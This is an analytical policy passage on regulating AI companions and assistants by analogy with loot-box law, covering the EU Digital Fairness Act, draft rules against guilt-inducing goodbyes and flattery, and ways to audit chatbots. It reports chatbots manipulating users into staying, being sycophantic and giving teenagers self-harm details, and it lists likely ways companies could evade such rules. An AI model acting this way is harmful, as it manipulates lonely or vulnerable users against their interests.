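It is hard to distinguish attachment from dependency. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child that it missed them and promises always to be there. No single message looks harmful, but months of them might lead the child to rely on the companion instead of on people. The same messages may affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differently. A provider would have to predict these effects before release, and the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that a short test would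 be unreliable, because users' sadness rose mainly in the last week.

Roeingh also criticises Article 14 for not expressly addressing how companies train their models, since training can produce agreeable, relationship-like behaviour. This gap may matter less than it seems, because the provider would be responsible for how the system behaves, whatever the cause. A company that found its chatbot making children dependent would have to retrain or restrict it. A specific rule on training could also go out of date within a year.

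The proposal's limit on memory is far more precise. By default, a chatbot could not use information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones. The Commission reasons that memory lets a system collect sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. OpenAI's experience gives this some support, since the company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. A chatbot that can't remember earlier conversations will also seem less like a friend.

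Forgetting would have disadvantages for children too. A girl who spent Monday evening learning quadratic equations with an assistant would have to explain on Tuesday what she had found difficult. If she had mentioned suicidal thoughts on Monday, it could be dangerous for the assistant to forget them, so the proposal makes an exception for safety. But a provider cannot tell which remarks matter for safety without storing and analysing a good deal of what children say, which is part of what the rule was meant to prevent.

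### What the Digital Fairness Act would do to loot boxes

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the main EU directive on unfair commercial practices, which each country had to write into its own law, with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would also add a chapter on "digital fairness".

The proposal would regulate "paid-for variable reward systems", which avoids the argument about gambling. The definition does not depend on whether a prize has a cash value, so it would treat a *Counter-Strike* skin and a locked football card alike. Companies would have to publish the odds and let every player switch the feature off, and they could not offer it to minors.

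Games would also have to show the real-money value of anything they price in a virtual currency that players buy. If a game is directed at minors, or the company knows that minors use it, the currency would have to be off by default for them until a parent approves it, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. In *Genshin Impact*, an adult would see the price of a Wish in euros beside the price in Primogems. A fifteen-year-old with a parent's approval could buy currency and spend it on other things, but could not buy a Wish.

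*Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, had asked for more: a ban on all paid loot boxes and premium virtual currencies, for adults as well as children. The Commission's compromise fits the evidence better, since the research is too weak to justify a ban for adults. But the off switch may not help heavy spenders much, because a player who feels compelled to open another box can turn the feature back on.

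The games industry objects that the proposal would treat every game rated below PEGI 18 as aimed at children. Since PEGI now rates games with loot boxes at least 16, this would include games already labelled as unsuitable for younger children. The objection is reasonable for games that few teenagers play. But a 16 rating marks a game as suitable for sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds, who are minors. *EA Sports FC 27* has that rating and belongs to a football series with a large young audience, so it would be odd to exempt it. Companies could still sell loot boxes to adults in such games if they checked ages reliably, but few have shown interest in doing so.

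### What it would do to assistants

Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or that otherwise distort their economic behaviour. The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar ban, but it covers only online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces. A chatbot that talks to one user at a time may not count as one. Article 10 would apply to every business with an online interface.

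The proposal's definition of a "transactional decision" would help users who have trouble leaving. Consumer law protects these decisions, and Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal expressly includes the decision to continue using a service. An AI companion that makes a user feel guilty for saying goodbye would therefore be influencing a protected decision, even if the user never pays anything.

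Under the proposal, circumstances can also make a person vulnerable, so a company would have to take account of a "specific misfortune" grave enough to impair someone's judgment. Many people turn to AI companions after a death or a break-up, and this wording describes their situation better than the categories in the AI Act do.

A provider could still argue that Article 10 regulates interfaces, meaning buttons, menus and layouts, and that a chatbot's sentence is not an interface. The counterargument is that conversation serves the same function in a chatbot as buttons and menus do elsewhere. Hiding an exit button would clearly manipulate users, and a chatbot's plea to stay can have the same effect. Courts would probably have to settle this. Flattery would be a harder case than a plea to stay because it does not interfere with anything the user is trying to do.

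The proposal would also let users turn off addictive features. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU texts to use the term "addictive design" in provisions that would bind companies.

It is less certain whether an AI that simulates a relationship counts as an addictive feature. Shortly before the proposal was published, journalists who had seen a leaked draft reported that it covered AI systems that simulate human relationships to prolong use. 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial website, summarises these reports. They are evidence of what officials were considering, but they do not settle what the published proposal means. The question matters most for adults, because the KIDS Act would already cover minors. If simulated relationships count, an adult could tell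 a companion app to stop pleading and keep using the rest of the service. Otherwise, they would have to rely on the general ban on manipulation.

The proposal's advertising rules would also affect assistants. Article 12 would forbid companies to target adverts using sensitive data, which under EU law includes information about health. If a user told an assistant that she was depressed, the provider could not use that to choose her adverts, though it probably could use the fact that her boyfriend had left her. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a wider ban on adverts that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not contain one.

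### Updates, evasion and fines

Legislators cannot foresee every trick, and the Dutch gambling regulator could not act against six risky games because the law did not cover them. The Digital Fairness Act is meant to avoid this problem with a blacklist of designs that are illegal in all circumstances. A leaked draft listed ten, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). The Commission could add more without a new law. If guilt-inducing goodbyes turned out to be common, it could add them, and authorities would no longer have to prove manipulation in each case.

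This power may face a legal challenge. The EU treaties allow the Commission to change only the non-essential parts of a law, and a company could argue that what counts as illegal is an essential part. Sibony and colleagues welcome the power and want it to cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices.

Article 29 bans any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the digital fairness rules. This is useful because a company can hide required information and still comply with a disclosure rule, as the makers of *MaguMagu 2024* did in South Korea by putting the game's odds behind a gear icon. Under Article 29, an authority could challenge a company that hid the off switch in the same way, without needing a specific rule on where to put it.

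The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for violations that affect many EU countries. National authorities would have a lower maximum, which each country must set at 4% or more of turnover in the countries concerned. If a company earned €10 billion worldwide and €500 million in the countries where it broke the rules, the Commission could fine it up to €600 million, while a national authority could fine it up to €20 million if its country had chosen the lowest permitted maximum.

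Neither European proposal is law yet, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the texts. The Digital Fairness Act would then apply 12 months after entering into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes as short for a law that would require companies across the EU to redesign their interfaces.

### Is an off switch enough, and is there enough evidence?

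European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of civil liberties groups, thinks the Commission has left too much of the work to users. In *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), EDRi had asked for features that encourage people to spend time or money to be off by default. Domínguez de Olazábal, who states EDRi's objection in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), still welcomes much of the proposal, including its new bans on manipulative design.

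Game companies' behaviour supports EDRi's position. In Germany, only one game in two years earned a lower age rating by keeping spending off by default, which suggests that companies expect defaults to matter a great deal. A switch has a further weakness in assistants, because a user who mistakes flattery for honesty has no reason to look for one.

Some people want these features and may resent having to ask for them, which is an argument for an off switch. But they would have to ask only once, whereas someone who does not realise that a companion is manipulating them may never find the switch. EDRi's default seems clearly better for pleas and guilt-tripping when users say goodbye, which hardly anyone would choose. The case for it is weaker for warmth in general, because people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues preferred moderately warm chatbots to cold ones.

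The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, objects that clinical evidence for addictive design is missing. This is a fair criticism of the label "addictive". The World Health Organization recognises a gaming disorder but has no such diagnosis for chatbots. In one of the few trials that compared an AI companion with another activity, word games were more habit-forming. A legal definition of "addictive" can also become very broad. Lecher reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation made this complaint about California's new social media law, which it thinks would effectively bar everyone under 16 from social media.

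However, consumer law does not require proof of illness. An authority acting against a misleading price only has to show that it was likely to change what people bought. Experiments have shown that manipulative goodbyes change what people do, which is enough to justify a rule against manipulation. ITIF's objection would be much stronger against a rule that limited how long adults may talk to a chatbot.

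The Commission's impact assessment, which Domínguez de Olazábal cites, estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, or about €30 for each person in the EU. The figure includes the value of lost time, so it depends on how many of the lost hours people would rather have spent on something else.

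## Which loot box rules could be applied to assistants?

A ban on a single, well-defined tactic is the loot box rule best suited to assistants, because an inspector can recognise a chatbot asking a user to stay almost as easily as a loot box. Gambling law is the least suitable. Disclosure, age limits and off switches could each address part of the problem, but most of them would work better against retention tactics than against flattery.

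Experience with games suggests four questions to ask about any such rule. Japan could end complete gacha quickly because officials could define the scheme and see it in a game, and because companies could remove it and keep the rest of the game. Belgium's ban did badly partly because many companies earned most of their money from the thing it prohibited. For assistants, the answers depend on the behaviour:

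| Question | Loot box | Guilt at goodbye | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a rule define it? | Yes | Yes, with some doubtful cases | Only by reference to what the user deserved to hear |
| Can an outsider see it? | Yes, by playing the game | Yes, by saying goodbye | Often not from the reply alone |
| Can the company remove it without spoiling the product? | Yes, but it may lose most of its revenue | Yes | Partly, because the assistant may turn cold |
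| Does the company earn from it directly? | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |

The last row is good news for regulators because a company has little reason to defend a behaviour that earns it little money. The exception is an app that sells extra messages, since it profits whenever a user stays for another one.

### Gambling, medical device and product liability law

Asking an assistant for advice involves no stake, so gambling law could apply only if an app sold randomized items, such as random pictures of a companion. Those items would be ordinary loot boxes.

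Medical device law looks more promising because some people use chatbots for depression or loneliness, but in both the EU and the United States, whether it applies depends mainly on what the maker says the product is for. A company whose app is a medical device because it offers to treat depression could therefore usually avoid the law by advertising the same app as a friend, much as game companies avoided gambling law by blocking resale.

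Product liability law, which makes companies pay for injuries caused by defective products, has already had some effect. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intimate conversations with a companion chatbot, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued its maker, Character Technologies. In May 2025 a federal judge let her claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead. Dobson Santiago's *The Listener's First Amendment* reports that the case settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. Apple's settlement in Antwerp also prevented a higher court from reviewing a loot box case.

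State governments are also using general law. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (Calvert, 2026) predicts that other plaintiffs will copy that suit and that legislators will study it for behaviour they might prohibit.

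These laws can be applied to the most serious harms without a new statute. They are poorly suited to everyday flattery, because product liability generally covers physical injury, not financial losses such as a man's savings spent on a bad café. They also apply only after someone has been harmed.

### Two draft rules and five replies

The assistant's version of Japan's ban would prohibit one tactic and leave the rest of the conversation alone. A rule against making users feel guilty for leaving might read:

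> When a user says they are leaving, the assistant must not say or imply that their departure hurts, disappoints or wrongs it. It may urge a user who seems in danger to contact people who can help.

A rule against flattery might read:

> An assistant must not praise or agree with a user more than the facts and the user's interests support.

The goodbye rule applies to what the assistant writes, so nobody has to prove that the user felt guilty. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* found that curiosity and anger explained why people stayed in its experiments, while guilt did not. Many people also answered the chatbot's pleas out of politeness. A rule that required evidence of guilt would miss most of the chatbot replies it was meant to cover.

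Suppose the man who wants to open a café shows an assistant his business plan, says that he prefers the corner site to a cheaper one, and adds that he is going to bed. Here is how the two rules apply to five possible replies:

| Reply | Goodbye rule | Flattery rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Good night. Check the rent before you sign anything." | Complies | Complies |
| "Good night. You're right, the corner site is better." | Complies | Depends on the two sites |
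| "Good night. It's a brilliant plan." | Complies | Depends on the plan |
| "Good night. I'll miss you. You're such good company." | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| "Already? I thought I mattered more to you than sleep." | Breaks the rule | Complies |

The goodbye rule leaves one doubtful case and the flattery rule leaves three. These totals depend on the set of replies, but the doubts have different causes. An inspector can apply the goodbye rule by reading two messages. Its one doubtful case arises because "I'll miss you" may or may not suggest that leaving hurts the assistant, and a regulator could settle that for every future case by adding a sentence to the rule.

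In the flattery cases, the inspector has to assess the café plan itself to tell whether "It's a brilliant plan" is fair or sycophantic, and no extra sentence would settle the question.

Measures of agreement between raters support this contrast. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, agreement between the two people who classified replies to goodbyes was 0.91 or higher for every app. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), agreement was 0.67 among three people who used a written test to judge 48 conversations for sycophancy. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), agreement among five raters was 0.58 on whether a reply was sycophantic and only 0.21 on how severe the sycophancy was. These comparisons are rough because the studies used different statistics and the people who classified the replies to goodbyes had devised the categories themselves.

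However, one result suggests that flattery is easier to judge consistently than retention tactics. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) slightly reworded users' messages to test whether an AI judge's verdicts on the assistants' replies would change. The verdict changed in 14 of 36 comparisons for "engagement hooks" and in 4 of 36 for flattery. But the paper defined a hook as anything that extends a conversation beyond what the user asked for, which is far broader than a plea after a goodbye. A rule against such pleas is clearer than a general ban on prolonging conversations because it applies only after the user says goodbye.

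### A narrower flattery rule

A flattery rule is easier to apply if it prohibits inconsistency rather than excessive flattery. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, includes rules of this kind. Under these rules, an assistant should change a well-supported view when the user supplies new evidence, but not merely because the user insists, claims seniority or is upset.

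An inspector could submit the café plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a competitor's. If the assistant calls it brilliant the first time and risky the second, the praise depended on the stated author, and the inspector can show this without knowing how good the plan is. But an assistant that called every plan brilliant would pass. A user who sees only one of the two answers could not detect a violation, so enforcement would depend on tests by outsiders rather than users' complaints.

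### When a chatbot should not let the user go

"Goodbye" may be a warning sign when it comes from someone with suicidal thoughts, so the draft rule lets an assistant continue the conversation, but only to direct the person to other people.

This limit matters when a user in crisis refuses outside help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 chatbots in 150 conversations each. Researchers opened each conversation by disclosing suicidal thoughts, then refused the chatbot's suggestions of outside help. They measured how many refusals it took before each chatbot stopped recommending help, and how often it presented itself as the user's source of support. The exception is meant for a chatbot that repeats a crisis line's number, not for one that writes "Stay here with me, I'm all you need," which is a retention tactic used when it could do the most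 damage.

### Likely ways round the two rules

Game companies responded to the ban on complete gacha by introducing new kinds of random draw. We can only infer how assistant companies would respond to these rules, since neither exists, but several of the likely methods are already in use.

The easiest way around the goodbye rule is to make users curious instead of guilty. "Before you go, there's something I want to tell you" does not suggest that leaving hurts anyone, and such teasers kept people longest in the experiment. A regulator could extend the rule to cover teasers, but would have to exempt useful reminders, such as one that the user's train leaves at seven.

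A company could also have its chatbot try to prolong the conversation before the user says goodbye. People interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that ended every turn with another question. When one man told his companion that he felt better after talking about a bad mood, the conversation could naturally have stopped there, but the companion asked whether the feeling was "a soft warmth, or just relief". Another companion told a student leaving for school that it wanted to hear about his day that evening. Neither reply would break the goodbye rule. A company might instead send the plea later, as a notification, or blame a character's possessiveness on the user who created it.

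The flattery rule would be even easier to evade. An assistant could leave out the plan's faults without praising it, or treat the decision as settled and ask what colour the awning will be. It could also add one trivial criticism to a page of admiration, or write that "many investors would love this". Each reply would encourage the man as much as open praise, but an inspector would struggle to show that any of them went beyond the facts.

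Companies might also go too far in complying. Pulipaka and colleagues describe a "paternalism trap", in which an assistant gets the facts right but ignores what the user is going through. If a man says that his friends humiliated him for believing that the earth is flat, the assistant should tell him that the earth is round and also acknowledge that the humiliation was painful. A company afraid of fines for flattery might train its assistant only to correct him.

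### Publishing a sycophancy rate

A game company knows the odds of each prize because it sets them. Flattery has no preset odds, so someone would have to measure how often an assistant flatters users in a standard test.

In EUDAIMONIA, for example, Huang and colleagues tested 26 models with 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations. They checked for nine faults, including flattery, claims to have emotions and failure to admit to being an AI. The models failed between 13.8% and 67.3% of the checks, and the average failure rate for flattery was 54%.

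The researchers chose messages that had already provoked faults in older models, so these figures do not mean that assistants flatter users in half of ordinary conversations. A low overall score can also hide a high failure rate on one kind of check. GPT-6 Astra had the second-lowest total, 19.2%, but failed 58.9% of the checks on admitting that it was an AI. If a company could choose its own test, it would probably choose one that made its assistant look good, so an outside body would have to set the test.

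A rate could still help users decide how far to trust praise. Suppose 20 of every 100 café plans are sound, and an assistant praises all 20. If it also praises 30% of the 80 unsound plans, it praises 44 plans in all, and its praise is right 45% of the time. If a second assistant praises all 20 sound plans but only 10% of the unsound ones, its praise is right 71% of the time. The man with the café would do better to ask the second assistant, though he still wouldn't know whether his own plan was sound.

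Few people are likely to do this calculation. Only about a fifth of Chinese players who saw loot box odds said that they spent less as a result, even though the odds concerned money they were about to spend. A sycophancy rate would be more useful to schools choosing an assistant, journalists comparing products and regulators deciding whom to investigate. These uses are the reason to keep disclosure, much as PEGI's labels proved useful when PEGI later relied on them to identify games that needed a higher rating.

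### Age limits for features or for whole assistants

PEGI rates a game at least 12 if players lose something by staying away. The same criterion would suit an AI companion that acts hurt when a child misses a day, and an app store could display the rating. Brazil's approach would go further and bar minors from such features.

Age limits work for retention tactics because a company can remove those tactics from the version that children use. They work less well for flattery, which is part of ordinary replies. An age limit on the whole assistant would stop children from getting homework help as well as flattery. Companies also change their models often, so an age rating could go out of date within months unless someone repeated the test.

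Age limits depend on knowing who is a child, which has been a weak point in games. Age checks may improve. Meta's settlement of a case over teenagers' use of social media, described below, requires it within a year to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with set levels of accuracy. Even accurate age checks would not help adults such as the man with the café.

### An off switch

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would let every player turn off loot boxes. An assistant could have similar switches for follow-up questions, notifications, memory of earlier conversations and displays of emotion. An inspector could test each one by comparing replies with the switch on and off.

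On/off switches suit features that some users like and others don't. They make little sense for an assistant's pleas to stay when a user says goodbye, and banning those pleas would be simpler.

A "frank" setting for flattery would not help users who mistake flattery for honesty. It might also make assistants cold, as models tended to become when Pulipaka and colleagues told them to put accuracy first. The setting is worth having, but it cannot be the main protection.

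### Self-regulation

Despite written promises, British games sold loot boxes to children without a parent's consent, and OpenAI released a sycophantic GPT-4o. Goedecke argues in *The case for regulating AI companions* that such failures are not simple mistakes. He thinks a company that sells to the general public will drift towards flattery because it attracts new users, while one that sells to programmers has less reason to. He infers this from the companies' markets and gives no revenue figures.

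In EUDAIMONIA, the lowest failure rate fell from 27.2% for a model released in April 2026 to 13.8% for one released in September, although no law required this. Huang and colleagues had published their opening messages in May, so companies could have trained on them. But the two models with the lowest failure rates, both released in September, also did best on longer conversations that the researchers had kept private, which suggests the improvement was real.

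Progress was uneven. Models from DeepSeek and Alibaba stayed at around 60%, and three versions of Claude Opus barely changed between February and September. Companies can evidently reduce these behaviours voluntarily when they want to. But as with loot boxes, voluntary effort leaves users of other companies' products unprotected, so it is more useful for supplying tests and wording for laws than for replacing them.

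### Do users want the warmth?

People choose a companion chatbot because it is warm. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, point out that such an app can't work without human-like behaviour. Most documented conversations with companions have been harmless, and some users say a chatbot made them less lonely or helped them when they were suicidal. On this view, a regulator who removes the warmth is deciding for adults what sort of company they may enjoy. This objection is weaker for loot boxes, because most players would be happy to get the prize without the gamble.

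This is a strong argument against a broad rule on flattery or simulated affection, but a weak one against the goodbye rule, which would still allow a companion to be affectionate, funny and pleased to see the user. The companion could still say "Sleep well, I enjoyed this", for example. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companions, makes a similar distinction in its design guidance. It accepts warm replies but advises against implying that the AI has needs the user must satisfy.

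Some adults enjoy a jealous or possessive character, and the rule could allow one if they ask for it, as Huang and colleagues' code does for adults who explicitly request role-play. But Teo and colleagues describe vulnerabilities that emerge during months of conversation and that nobody could have identified at the start. A woman who chose a clingy character for fun in January may find it hard to leave by June, so the app should ask her from time to time whether she still wants it.

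### Does the US constitution protect what a chatbot writes?

Unlike a rule about selling random prizes, which regulates a sale, a rule about what an assistant may write regulates words. The First Amendment to the US constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, but no appeal court appears to have decided whether it protects a chatbot's output.

Character Technologies raised a free speech defence in the Garcia case. Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", according to the Florida broadcaster WUFT (2025), but she accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's messages. Garcia's lawyers had cited a 1983 case in which a court refused to recognise the free speech rights of Blackie, a talking cat. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection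 for AI chatbots in civil case*, they argued that there is no speech without a person behind it, and the company called the comparison misplaced. FIRE, a free speech organisation, argues that Conway broke with a long tradition of protecting new media.

Dobson Santiago bases the best version of the defence on the listener's rights, so it does not depend on whether a chatbot can speak. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign communist propaganda only to Americans who asked for it. The recipients had rights of their own, even if the foreign governments that sent the propaganda had none. Similarly, an adult may have a right to read what a chatbot writes.

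Dobson Santiago would still allow rules on how a company designs a product, but not on the ideas it conveys. He admits that this distinction is hard to maintain for chatbots, because a design that manipulates a lonely teenager does so through words. The goodbye rule is probably easier to defend than the flattery rule. It applies only when the user wants to stop listening, and it withholds no information or opinion that the user asked for. The flattery rule would have officials decide which opinions an assistant may agree with. If a user praised a politician, a regulator would have to say how much agreement the facts supported, and an American court would very likely object.

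Recent rulings on social media give regulators some encouragement. In June 2026 a federal appeal court ruled for an Ohio law that restricts minors' use of social media, a decision that Masnick and Gellis's website Techdirt called a victory for moral panic. On 5 August Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors. He described such a feed as "merely a mirror" of users' interests (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). A flattering assistant could also be called a mirror because it repeats users' opinions back to them, but it composes new sentences, while a feed arranges posts that other people wrote. Davila's ruling was also preliminary and about children.

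A suit over a shooting at Florida State University may lead to a ruling on chatbots. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she is contesting the company's First Amendment defence. Until a higher court decides, American legislators would be safer with narrow rules on particular tactics, especially for minors.

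### Would social media, tobacco or professional duties be better models?

Social media resembles assistants more closely than loot boxes do in that users of both often spend time rather than money. Meta accepted limits on its social media in an August 2026 settlement with 52 attorneys general, for up to $17.1 billion and without admitting wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) lists restrictions on teenagers' night-time access and daily use, and an option to replace the personalised feed with a chronological one.

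That last remedy has no equivalent for assistants, because a conversation has no neutral order. Time limits would be easy to apply, though imprecise. Two other terms are worth copying. The first is that an independent auditor will see Meta's internal documents and raw data, a kind of access that loot box researchers almost never had, although the auditor's reports may stay confidential. The second is that Meta will accept stricter limits if TikTok, YouTube and Snap take on equivalent ones. This addresses a problem Xiao identified in Belgium, where companies that obeyed could lose customers to those that did not.

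Some people have called the settlement social media's "Big Tobacco" moment. The comparison is apt where a company knows its product is hard to give up and sells it to young people anyway, and in such cases taxes, health warnings and advertising bans might be reasonable for companion apps too. But smoking harms people even in small amounts and has no comparable benefits, whereas trials of chatbots have mostly found no harm on average over a few weeks. A tax on each message would also fall on people who are glad of the companionship, such as some widowers. Applying tobacco rules to companion apps would require much stronger evidence than researchers now have.

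The best model for regulating flattery is probably fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to put a client's interests before one's own. Trustees, lawyers and many financial advisers have this duty. An adviser who praised a client's café plan to keep the client happy would breach it. A court can compare the advice with what a loyal and competent adviser would have given, so the law does not have to define flattery in advance.

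Such a duty would be excessive for an assistant that writes limericks, but it would suit assistants that advise on money, health or law, where professional standards already exist. A court could enforce it only after a user had discovered the harm and could afford to sue. The judge would still have to assess the café, but courts already make similar assessments when people sue human advisers, and they can hear evidence about the rent.

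## How could a regulator test whether an assistant complies?

A regulator could test compliance with the goodbye rule by having simulated users say goodbye to an assistant several hundred times and counting the replies that break the rule. This would show how often the assistant breaks it, but not why. To learn whether the company had trained or selected the behaviour, the regulator would need the company's records, and stronger legal powers to obtain them.

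### Why assistants are harder to audit than games

Xiao could audit 100 iPhone games in Belgium, working alone with one phone, because a loot box stays in the game's shop. Anyone who opens the same version of the game can find it, and a screenshot proves it was there. Still, researchers don't always agree about what they see. In a review of Xiao's plan, Karhulahti (2022, *Has the "ban" of loot boxes eliminated them from Belgian mobile games?*) mentions a disagreement rate of 22.9% between two earlier studies.

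An assistant's replies are partly random, so the same message can get a different reply each time. Suppose a companion app tries to make users feel guilty after 10% of goodbyes. An inspector who says goodbye once has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad reply.

Companies also change their models without notice. OpenAI began withdrawing a sycophantic version of GPT-4o three days after it finished the release. A regulator that tested ChatGPT a few weeks before or after would have missed the problem.

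An assistant's behaviour can change as a conversation gets longer. Goutbeek describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, whose researchers posed as 13-year-olds. They got ChatGPT to explain self-harm within two minutes, and after 65 minutes it produced a detailed suicide plan. A five-minute test would have missed the suicide plan. Memory causes a similar problem, because a tester with a day-old account cannot see how a companion treats someone it has talked to every night for six months.

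Test accounts may not resemble the people a rule is meant to protect. An assistant might give balanced answers to factual questions but agree with everything a lonely user says. Goutbeek adds that it might use guilt only in some languages, and the EU has 24 official ones.

### Designing the audit

To enforce the goodbye rule, a regulator could start with the most popular products, as game researchers did, and add a random selection of smaller ones so that their makers cannot assume nobody will check. App store charts would not be enough to find them all, because many chatbots run on websites. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), a study of assistants that manipulate vulnerable customers, cites a finding that more than 10,000 websites use chatbots supplied by outside companies. The business that installs a chatbot can give it instructions that customers never see, and developers train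 models to prioritize those instructions over the customer's. The same model may therefore behave well on one site and badly on another, so the regulator has to test the finished product.

The next step is to write personas, which describe the invented users. One might be a widower who chats every evening, and another a student who needs to sleep before an exam. Some should be contented people, for comparison. The personas should also say goodbye in different ways. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* identified farewells in real conversations using a list of 60 expressions, including misspellings and abbreviations such as "gtg", and an audit could use a similar list.

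An AI model can play the personas, but it may be more polite or more forthcoming than a real person. The regulator should therefore compare some of its simulated conversations with real ones that users have agreed to share. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) makes such a comparison but warns that a single AI judge labelled both the companion's behaviour and what the user revealed, so one impression may have influenced both sets of labels. Separate judges would avoid this.

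With 20 personas and 20 conversations each, the regulator would collect 400 goodbyes. Each conversation should start from a new account or a blank history, so that the assistant's memory of one test doesn't affect the next. The regulator should also use a smaller set of accounts to talk to the assistant for a month or more without clearing the history.

Software can run most of these conversations, but it needs supervision. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) describes an AI agent sent to request personal data from 100 data brokers and look for manipulative design. The agent recognised several kinds of obstruction well, but security barriers and unstable browsing prevented it from completing some requests. An auditor should report such failures, because an app that blocks testers could otherwise appear to comply.

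The simulated user may also depart from the script. *AI Watchdog* (2026) placed manipulative messages at chosen points in live conversations, and the researchers had to check that the messages had appeared there. In a goodbye audit, the persona might say "I should probably sleep soon" and carry on chatting. Auditors should remove such cases before scoring the assistant's replies, because choosing what to remove afterwards could bias the result.

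Two people should then score each reply against the written rule without knowing which product it came from. At a minute per reply, 400 replies would take each of them less than seven hours. A third person could settle disagreements. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* left out replies on which its two raters disagreed, which made little difference because they almost always agreed. If a regulator with a vaguer rule left out such replies, it might discard the hardest cases.

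For larger audits, an AI judge could score the replies once the regulator has compared its scores with human ones. The overall rate of agreement is a poor test of the judge, because if 9% of replies break the rule, a judge that approves everything will still agree with the humans 91% of the time. The regulator needs to know what share of the replies that break the rule the judge catches, and what share of the acceptable ones it wrongly flags.

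The regulator should fix all these choices, and the result that would count as a violation, before testing begins. Karhulahti made Xiao justify even an error allowance of two games in 100. The regulator should repeat the audit whenever the model changes. If companies don't have to announce updates, a short weekly test could show when a full audit is needed.

### An example with 400 goodbyes

Washington and Oregon require companies to take "reasonable measures" against retention tactics, so an occasional bad reply is not necessarily a violation. Suppose a regulator considers a company's measures inadequate if more than 5% of goodbyes draw a guilt-inducing reply. It tests a hypothetical companion app and gets such a reply to 37 of 400 goodbyes, or 9.25%.

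Another 400 goodbyes would probably give a slightly different number. The usual formula for a 95% interval around a rate *p* from *n* tests is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here the square root is about 0.0145, so the margin is 2.8 percentage points and the interval runs from about 6.4% to 12.1%. If the regulator repeated the audit many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the app's true rate. The whole interval is above 5%, so the app exceeds the limit.

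Smaller samples or rates closer to the limit can leave the question open:

| Guilt-inducing replies | Rate | 95% interval | Clearly above 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 100 | 9% | 3.4% to 14.6% | No |
| 28 of 400 | 7% | 4.5% to 9.5% | No |
| 37 of 400 | 9.25% | 6.4% to 12.1% | Yes |
| 70 of 1,000 | 7% | 5.4% to 8.6% | Yes |

The formula assumes that the scoring is correct. Suppose an AI judge catches 90% of bad replies but wrongly flags 3% of acceptable ones. If it flags 37 replies, the best estimate is that the sample contains only about 29 bad ones, a rate of 7.2%, with an interval of roughly 3.9% to 10.4%. The app no longer clearly exceeds the limit. People should therefore read every flagged reply and a sample of the others before the regulator accuses anyone.

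The formula also treats the 400 goodbyes as independent, although the 20 conversations with the same persona may have similar outcomes. If the correlation between them is 0.05, the interval widens to between 5.3% and 13.2%, which is still above the limit. When a regulator tests many products, some may also appear to break the limit by chance. Among 100 apps with a true rate of exactly 5%, about one would appear to exceed it in a test of this size, so the regulator should confirm a violation with a second sample before fining a company.

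### What the rate leaves out

A rate of 9.25% does not show that the app harmed any of its users, because the personas aren't real people. To measure harm, researchers would have to randomly assign real people to versions with and without such replies and follow them for months. The regulator doesn't need that study to enforce the goodbye rule, but it would need something like it to justify a much stricter one.

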